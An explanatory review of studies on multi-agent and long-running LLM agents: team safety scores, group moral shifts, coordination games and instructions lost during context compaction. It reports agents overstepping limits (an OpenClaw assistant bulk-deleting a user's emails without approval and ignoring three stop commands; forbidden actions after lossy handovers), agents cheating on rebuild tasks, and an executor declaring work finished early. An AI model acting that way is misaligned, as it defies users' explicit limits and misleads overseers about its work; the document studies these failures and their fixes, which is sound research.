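On the sepsis task, teams reliably returned to the single model's range only when they had both the document and the safety lead. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to the basic team's safety score, with the single model for comparison.

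| Model | Single model | Group chat | Safety document | Safety lead | Document and lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mythos Preview** | 59.5 | 54.2 | 53.5 | 78.9 | 84.2 |
| **Opus 4.7** | 35.7 | 15.9 | 15.8 | 23.1 | 29.0 |
| **Opus 4.6** | 34.8 | −2.8 | 7.3 | 37.6 | 36.1 |
| **Sonnet 4.6** | 0.9 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 15.9 | 19.1 |
| **Opus 4.1** | 4.7 | 6.3 | 10.5 | −0.6 | 10.9 |

Some of these teams scored higher than the single model, but their prompts also contained more about safety. The researchers therefore tested a single model with two extra sentences that made it responsible for the safety of its program, and included its scores in their target range. A high score also has a drawback, because a program that catches more cases has to treat more patients and costs more.

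Reviews did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the whole system. Making every coder responsible for safety did not reliably help either, although the coders had been told the goal and were allowed to fix problems anywhere. Knowing the goal and having permission to act on it seem to work better when one agent is clearly responsible for safety.

On the news task, the document and lead together brought teams of every model except Opus 4.6 to within a few points of the single model's score. Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind. Srinivasan and colleagues also repeated the ten consultancy tasks with an independent ethics lead. With Opus 4.1, adding the lead alone raised the team's conduct score above the single model's, and adding a safety document raised it further. They did not test a single consultant with a similar ethics prompt, so some of this improvement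 may come from the wording of the instructions.

The comparison did not control for the amount of computation. A team of nine agents can do much more work than one coder, but on the sepsis task it checked the finished program less often, so a shortage of computation probably does not explain the gap.

### How much the missing checks explain

If teams score lower because they fail to test their programs and fix the problems they find, the gap should shrink among runs that did the same amount of testing and fixing. Srinivasan and colleagues checked this with a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. Across all five models, a model working alone scored 24.1 points higher than the basic team on the sepsis task. After they accounted for testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it, the difference fell to 3.9 points, so differences in these steps account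 for 84% of the gap.

On the news task, the same calculation reduced the gap by only 16%, from 12.4 to 10.4 points, so most of that gap has some other cause. Even the sepsis figure does not prove that testing caused the difference, because the researchers assigned the team designs at random but could not assign which runs would include a test, and runs with a test may differ in other ways. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's final result, which could have influenced its judgement, although it had to support each finding with a quotation.

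The safety document seems to work in another way. It raised sepsis scores by 15 points on average, but testing and fixing explained only 6% of this improvement. The researchers think the document made coders more cautious in their own parts of the program, which would explain why it and the safety lead work better together.

### A job that anyone could do

Game theory offers another reason why a safety check might not happen, even if everyone wants it done. Suppose that any of eight coders can test the finished program. Each test costs the team 1, and releasing the program without a test costs it 10. A single coder would always test. If eight identical coders cannot agree who should do it, each tests with the same probability *p*. In equilibrium, one more test saves as much on average as it costs:

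10(1 − *p*)⁷ = 1.

This gives *p* ≈ 0.28. In about 7% of cases nobody tests, while in many others several coders do the same work. Appointing one tester avoids both problems.

This resembles the finding by Srinivasan and colleagues that a safety lead helped more reliably than shared responsibility. But that finding doesn't show that the coders were reasoning this way. In the basic team, nobody had made the coders responsible for the whole system, while the safety lead was explicitly told to take care of it. To check the equilibrium explanation, researchers would have to change how much effort testing takes, or what each coder expects the others to do, and see whether the coders respond as the theory predicts.

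*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) reports that when paired agents made decisions together, their statements about who was responsible had little connection with how far they compromised, so such statements may not explain the agents' choices. Adding a simple persona to the prompt was enough to change how much risk the agents took.

### Discussing moral dilemmas

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested groups whose members all had the same information, unlike the business tasks, where members had different jobs and information. Six models rated, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it is to harm someone to benefit a larger number of people. Each model answered alone, and also in groups of two or three copies that discussed the dilemma for six rounds and then gave private ratings.

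Groups of language models rated direct harm, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, as more acceptable than the model did alone. The odds of a rating above any given level were about 1.8 times as high for groups overall. The figure was 2.0 for pairs and 1.8 for groups of three, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemma 3 had the largest shift, with odds about five times as high. The shift for GPT-4.1 was statistically significant only in groups of three.

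There was no significant shift when the harm was indirect, as when flipping a switch diverts a danger towards one person. In separate dilemmas about harm through inaction, groups of Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1 became less willing to accept the harm. The results therefore do not show that groups of models are more utilitarian in general.

In one of the study's discussions, two agents consider a parent who must hand over one of two children to an enemy doctor or lose both. The first agent rates handing over one child at 2, the second rates it at 3, and the next ratings are 4 and 5. Each agent praises the other's argument and goes a little further. They finish at 6, and one of them privately gives a 7.

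Conformity probably plays a part, but it cannot fully explain why the average rating rises. If copies of a model only moved towards each other's ratings, the ratings would become more similar but no higher on average. Something else must raise them, such as the kind of argument that sways the models or the instruction to reach a consensus. Keshmirian and colleagues compared several explanations from moral psychology and found that the pattern differed from model to model.

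The comparison also does not show how much of the shift requires a group. The single model wrote one argument and gave a rating, while group members wrote several arguments, read the replies and were told to work towards agreement. The single model and the groups therefore differed in both computation and prompts. A single model that reconsidered its answer six times would have been a useful comparison, because its rating might have risen as well.

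### From two agents to ten thousand

Two or three agents may not show how a larger group behaves. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies populations of different sizes in a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they do not. Each agent's memory holds only its last five rounds, and no agent can observe the whole population.

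This is a coordination problem like the one with two buttons, except that both ways of matching have the same payoff. An agent that expects its partner to pick the first word with probability *q* has an expected payoff of 150*q* − 50 if it picks that word too, and 100 − 150*q* if it picks the other. It should therefore pick whichever word it thinks its partner is more likely to use, since the payoffs themselves don't favour either word.

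The populations nevertheless developed strong preferences. Among 24 agents, interaction could strengthen or reverse the model's initial preference, or create one where there was none. All four models had nearly the same initial preferences between "her" and "his", but populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while those of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". In one case with GPT-4o, the share of populations that settled on the favoured word rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100% as the populations grew.

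A few chance matches early on can decide the result in a small population, but they average out in a large one, where the model's usual response to its memories determines the result. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. One of Llama's initial preferences reversed only in populations of at least six agents.

Simulating thousands of language models would be expensive, so Flint and colleagues first recorded each model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory. Five rounds allow 1,365 different memories, including shorter ones from the start of the game. For very large populations, they then calculated how the share *x*ₖ of agents with memory *k* changes over time:

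d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

The sum runs over all pairs of memories *i* and *j*, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with memory *i* has memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*. The shares stop changing when everyone uses the same word, and sometimes when the population uses a mixture of both. If both words are stable, the population's starting point and the model's tendencies determine which one it settles on.

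These stable states correspond to equilibria of the game, so this experiment comes closest to showing an equilibrium effect. But each model only produces a likely next word from a description of recent rounds, without calculating an equilibrium, and many such responses together lead the population to one. The comparison with a single agent is also limited, because an agent without a partner has no coordination problem and only its first choice can serve as a baseline.

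### Facts divided among four agents

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents discuss two options, such as two job candidates, and then vote. The facts that all four know favour the worse option. Each agent also has facts of its own, and these show that the other option is better.

Groups of Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority in about 85% of 400 cases, compared with between 17% and 36% for other models. Four people voting by coin toss would give the better option at least three votes 31% of the time, so most of these results are no better than guessing. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option almost every time.

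The task was therefore easy, and the groups could have shared everything they knew. They failed either because members kept decisive facts to themselves or because the others gave those facts too little weight. The voting results do not separate this loss of information from conformity. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) gives clearer evidence that teams can weigh opinions badly. Even when teams knew which member was the expert, they fell short of the expert's performance by 6.3% to 41.1% because they looked for a compromise instead of relying on the expert, and larger teams did this more.

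Identical agents can also interfere with each other without any discussion. In one Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their separate versions of a program the same name. In another, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and only 117 jobs were accepted. This may have been a bad equilibrium, in which each agent gains by asking more often while the rest do the same, or the agents may just have had the same idea.

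Anthropic also tested whether role prompts help by giving groups of agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game. It instructed each group to organise itself, form specialised teams or take orders from a chief executive. The choice of instructions made little difference, and all the games were poor. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files, while Sonnet 5 shared files and still completed most of its changes.

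### Where teams keep up

Results for ordinary performance are also mixed. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) summarises earlier work in which teams tend to help when a task's parts are independent and tend to do worse when each step depends closely on the others.

Searching software for security flaws is a task of the first kind. Anthropic gave 45 Mythos Preview agents a shared forum and let them choose where to look in 15 projects. They found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents that worked separately on assigned sections. The comparison is uneven, because the group processed 27 million tokens (pieces of text) and the separate agents 6.5 million. The separate agents were also limited to central code, and about half of the group's finds were outside it. Within that code, both methods found a similar number of flaws per token. They had only 12 flaws in common, so using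 both would find more than using either alone.

A team can also be less domineering than a single agent. *Differences in Alignment Behaviour between Single-Agent and Multi-Agent AI Systems* describes a simulation in which Claude Sonnet 4 has to look after ten plane crash survivors on an island.

 

The model took command when it worked alone, and nearly 70% of its actions were leading and giving orders. Teams of three were less decisive and sometimes contradicted each other about who was still alive, but they left some medical decisions to the survivors. The post covers only three runs of each kind. It also warns that the setup may explain the difference, since the agents could not hold a real discussion with the survivors and their instructions favoured action over seeking agreement.

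## Long tasks handed from one context to the next

A language model can only use the text in its context window, and a long task eventually fills that window. Even an agent working alone then becomes a series of sub-agents, each starting from whatever text the previous one left. The scaffold, the software that passes text to the model and carries out its actions, determines how much information about earlier work each sub-agent receives.

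### What the next call sees

Coding agents usually deal with a full context window through compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) explains that most scaffolds do this when the window is about 90–95% full. The scaffold prompts the model to summarise its work so far, then replaces the earlier text with the summary. Other scaffolds have one agent write a handover note for a successor, or have an orchestrator divide the task and write a brief for each worker.

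| What the next call sees | Closest case in the theory |
|---|---|
| **The full history** | Perfect recall |
| **A summary of its own work** | Forgetting between steps |
| **A predecessor's note** | Forgetting, if the chain counts as one agent |
| **An orchestrator's brief** | A team whose members have separate information |
| **The same brief as an earlier call** | Absentmindedness |

Under Tewolde and colleagues' test, an agent loses perfect recall as soon as two different histories can produce the same summary. The last row applies when, for example, a worker receives the brief "remind the customer to pay" twice and has no record of earlier reminders. Files can restore some of the lost memory, but only if the agent reads them.

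### How a missing instruction changes a choice

Suppose a user wants help with a crowded inbox:

1. The user asks the agent to suggest emails to delete, and to delete nothing without approval.
2. The agent reads thousands of emails and picks out 40. Its window is now full.
3. The summary reads: "Task: clean up inbox. Found 40 promotional emails. Next: deal with them."
4. The user writes "continue", and the agent deletes the emails.

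The agent may have wanted to follow the user's wishes throughout. Say that doing so is worth 1, asking a user who has already given permission is worth 0.8, and deleting without permission is worth −5. If *p* is the probability that the user required approval, the two options are worth

delete: (1 − *p*) − 5*p* = 1 − 6*p*,

ask: 0.8(1 − *p*) + *p* = 0.8 + 0.2*p*.

Deleting is better only if *p* is below about 3%. With the full history, *p* is 1 and the agent asks. The summary would look the same if the user had allowed deletion, and it presents the emails as something to deal with, so an agent that sees only the summary may put *p* close to 0.

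### The inbox that an agent began to clear

Something very similar happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment. She had connected OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to her email. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she says she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction".

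Her screenshot shows the agent running commands to delete old emails in bulk while she told it to stop three times in three minutes. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

Some details remain unclear. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue saying she had earlier removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but might have missed some. The lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after Yue told it to stop, because she sent those messages after the compaction.

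### Measuring what summaries lose

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, re-created the case in 100 sessions with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. After the compaction, a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before the compaction, but deleted emails in 30 sessions afterwards. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where it did not (37%).

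Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Deletions may have continued in those 13 because the agent still had the same summary, which could describe the task as deleting emails.

Wang and colleagues also inserted standing instructions into long chats, research sessions and records of tool use. When models summarized these histories, the summaries kept only 17% of the instructions on average. Most of the models were fairly small, but GPT-5.4-mini's retention also ranged from 98% to 6.7%, depending on the setting. Retention was higher for shorter histories, reaching about 90% in tool-use sessions of 10,000 tokens.

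An agent that knew how often its summaries drop rules would be more careful. If one user in ten requires approval and summaries keep 17% of such rules, then when a summary doesn't mention the rule, there is still about an 8% chance that the user set one. With the payoffs above, that chance is high enough that the agent should ask.

Stronger models lose instructions too. Salle and colleagues studied agents that had to rebuild a program without copying it, going online or wrapping the original. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of these three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, although the scaffold had explicitly asked the model to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. But the agents that cheated had started before the first summary, so the missing rules can't explain why they began cheating.

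In 44 real coding sessions, the next summary omitted 19% of the users' instructions. It omitted 6% of instructions about what to build, 36% about how to work, and 37% about what to leave alone. An agent can tell from a half-finished program what the user wants built, but not that the user has forbidden it to touch a certain folder.

This also helps explain why standard tests can miss the problem. Two models with million-token windows compacted their context often enough to judge, and their scores barely changed when the scaffold compacted much earlier. The agents could recover their progress from files, and the scores mostly measured progress.

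### Summaries of summaries

An agent may also fail to pass something on because it never worked it out. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with 56 small games whose rules the player has to discover. In one setup, a single agent played a game eight times and kept its whole history. In the other, eight agents played once each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. That is enough space for the rules, since a reference model reached the goal in 95.8% of its attempts with a note by the games' designer and 0.6% without one.

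All six models learned less in the chain. After eight agents, a chain had got about as far as the single agent had after four attempts. Two further experiments showed where the loss came from:

- **Every agent receives the full record.** The chain does as well as the single agent, so changing agents costs nothing in itself.
- **Every agent receives a short note, but its writer has seen the full record.** For the two stronger of three models, this recovers 70–82% of the loss in the games where it was largest.

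The damage therefore comes mostly from what the writer has forgotten, and less from the reader having only a short note. Some rules can be found only by comparing several attempts. A writer that has seen only one attempt and an old note cannot make that comparison, and telling it to record evidence or keep a structured ledger made little difference.

### Notes that keep the fact but lose the order

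In Piccione and Rubinstein's officer example, a short order could pass on what to do without the information behind it. Handovers between agents can do the opposite and pass on the information without making clear what it requires. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer who correctly finds that a document needs security approval before anyone sends it. The handover note mentions the missing approval, but only as a formality, and the next agent asks to send the document.

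Repeated compression weakened 97.2% of such requirements and led to a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. Notes that left the problem for someone else to resolve weakened only 76.7% of requirements but led to a forbidden action in 60.8% of cases. The tests used handovers designed to put pressure on the requirement, and under the receiving agent's instructions a caveat alone was no reason to stop, so these figures do not show how common the problem is in ordinary use.

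An orchestrator can lose information in a single step. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) examines a system whose coding agent receives only what the orchestrator writes in each call. In 29 of 292 builds, the orchestrator had the name of a required data field but never passed it on. Of these builds, 24 were for a compliance-review task, where they averaged 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the rest.

### Google's comparison of agent teams

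Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study led by Google researchers, asked which tasks benefit from several agents. The first version, which Kahn (2025), in *Google researchers unlock some truths about getting AI agents to actually work*, summarised for *Fortune*, covered 180 experiments on four benchmarks. A 2026 revision covers 260 on six. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team:

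- **Independent:** agents work separately, and the system joins their results without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results.
- **Decentralised:** agents debate with each other.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs agents who can also exchange messages.

Teams and single agents had the same total token budget. The table shows the single agent's average score and the relative change for two kinds of team.

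| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial analysis** | 0.349 | +57% | +81% |
| **Command-line tasks** | 0.344 | +2% | −19% |
| **Web research** | 0.318 | −35% | 0% |
| **Office tasks** | 0.629 | −11% | −1% |
| **Fixing software** | 0.522 | −15% | −3% |
| **Crafting in Minecraft** | 0.568 | −70% | −50% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read company filings while another follows regulatory news, and the orchestrator combines what they find. Crafting an item is harder to divide because its steps depend on one another. In one example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item in three turns. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although every agent could already see the inventory. On crafting tasks, even the best kind of team, the hybrid,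 scored 39% below the single agent.

Part of this loss comes from the fixed budget, because messages between agents take tokens that a single agent can use for the task. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the teams would craft with a larger budget.

Kim and colleagues also estimate how far errors spread. Their measure of extra work caused by coordination failures is 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones, compared with 1 for a single agent. Independent teams failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents, on 63% of tasks compared with 53%. The proposed explanation for the spread of errors is that an orchestrator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer, whereas an independent team passes it straight through. But the measure did not predict performance once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

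The study's best-known rule is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is less certain than it looks, because the effect behind it is no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for correlation between results from the same benchmark. Office tasks are also an exception, since decentralised teams scored 6% higher than a single agent that already scored 0.629.

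### Do newer models change the picture?

The revision adds three models from around the end of 2025, tested only on web research. Over a single agent, the best team raised GPT-5.2's score from 0.45 to 0.48, Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.36 to 0.50 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.34 to 0.48, so the two models with the lower single-agent scores gained most. The study's formula predicted that hybrid teams would be best for all three models, and it was wrong each time. These tests included no crafting, so they don't show whether newer models still lose so much when a team divides up steps that depend on each other.

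Liu's experiments, which include the more recent gpt-6.1-sol, suggest that better models will not eliminate losses at handovers. Each model lost little at handovers in games it could learn within two attempts or could not learn at all. It lost the most in games of intermediate difficulty for that model, so a stronger model has the same problem with harder games.

### When nobody owned the hard parts

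Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, had hundreds of agents build a web browser from scratch. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents first had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. A lock let only one agent change the file at a time. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and twenty agents did about as much work as two or three would.

Replacing the lock with a simpler system removed some of the delay, but the agents became "risk-averse". They made small, safe changes and left the hard problems alone. Lin adds in *Towards self-driving codebases* that they were avoiding conflicts with each other's work.

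This resembles the case in which both sub-agents press B. If a redesign works only after several parts of a program have changed, an agent that changes only one part breaks the program. A small repair helps immediately. Each agent can therefore be sensible to choose small repairs, given what the others are doing, even though the project makes little progress. Lin's account fits this explanation but does not test it.

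Cursor next made one agent, the executor, solely responsible for carrying out a plan. This solved many of the coordination problems. But when the executor also had to plan, review and merge the work, it started to stop at random, do the workers' jobs itself and declare the project finished too early.

In the final design, a main planner is responsible for the whole task and writes no code. It can hand part of the task to a sub-planner, which is then responsible for that part. Each worker completes one job and sends back a note with its results, concerns and any departures from the plan. The system ran for a week and peaked at about 1,000 code changes an hour. Cursor did not compare the designs under controlled conditions, and Lin thinks the wording of the prompts mattered more than the scaffold or the choice of model.

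### Which repairs work

Keeping the user's instructions separate from the summary has the clearest experimental support. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and copy any standing rules into a list, which the scaffold attached to the summary. The list contained 90–95% of the rules. On a test with two possible answers, attaching the list raised the rate at which models followed the rules from about 54% to 93–96%. Such a list also needs a way to drop rules the user has withdrawn.

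Written plans help if agents can revise them. Cursor found that a plan fixed in advance was too rigid, and later told agents to rewrite their working notes often instead of adding to them. Liu's results suggest that agents should rewrite such notes from the original record rather than from the previous version.

Shared files preserve finished work well. But when Salle and colleagues had the scaffold save the full conversation to a file before each compaction and tell the agent where to find it, no model's score improved. One possible reason is that an agent is unlikely to search for a rule it doesn't know it has lost.

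A single owner makes the most sense for decisions that depend on each other, because it can change several of them together. But the owner can become a bottleneck. Cursor removed an agent that checked and merged other agents' work because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. The owner's context window also fills up, so the owner needs the original instructions as much as the workers do.

A check at the moment of action can work even when the agent's notes are faulty. When Sun and colleagues replayed a set of damaged handover notes, the next agent chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Telling it to check for authorisation first cut this to 1.6%, and restoring the full requirement to the notes cut it to zero. The check does not repair the notes, so a later agent that skips it can still go wrong. A delete command that will not run without the user's confirmation would avoid this, because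 it does not rely on the agent remembering to ask.
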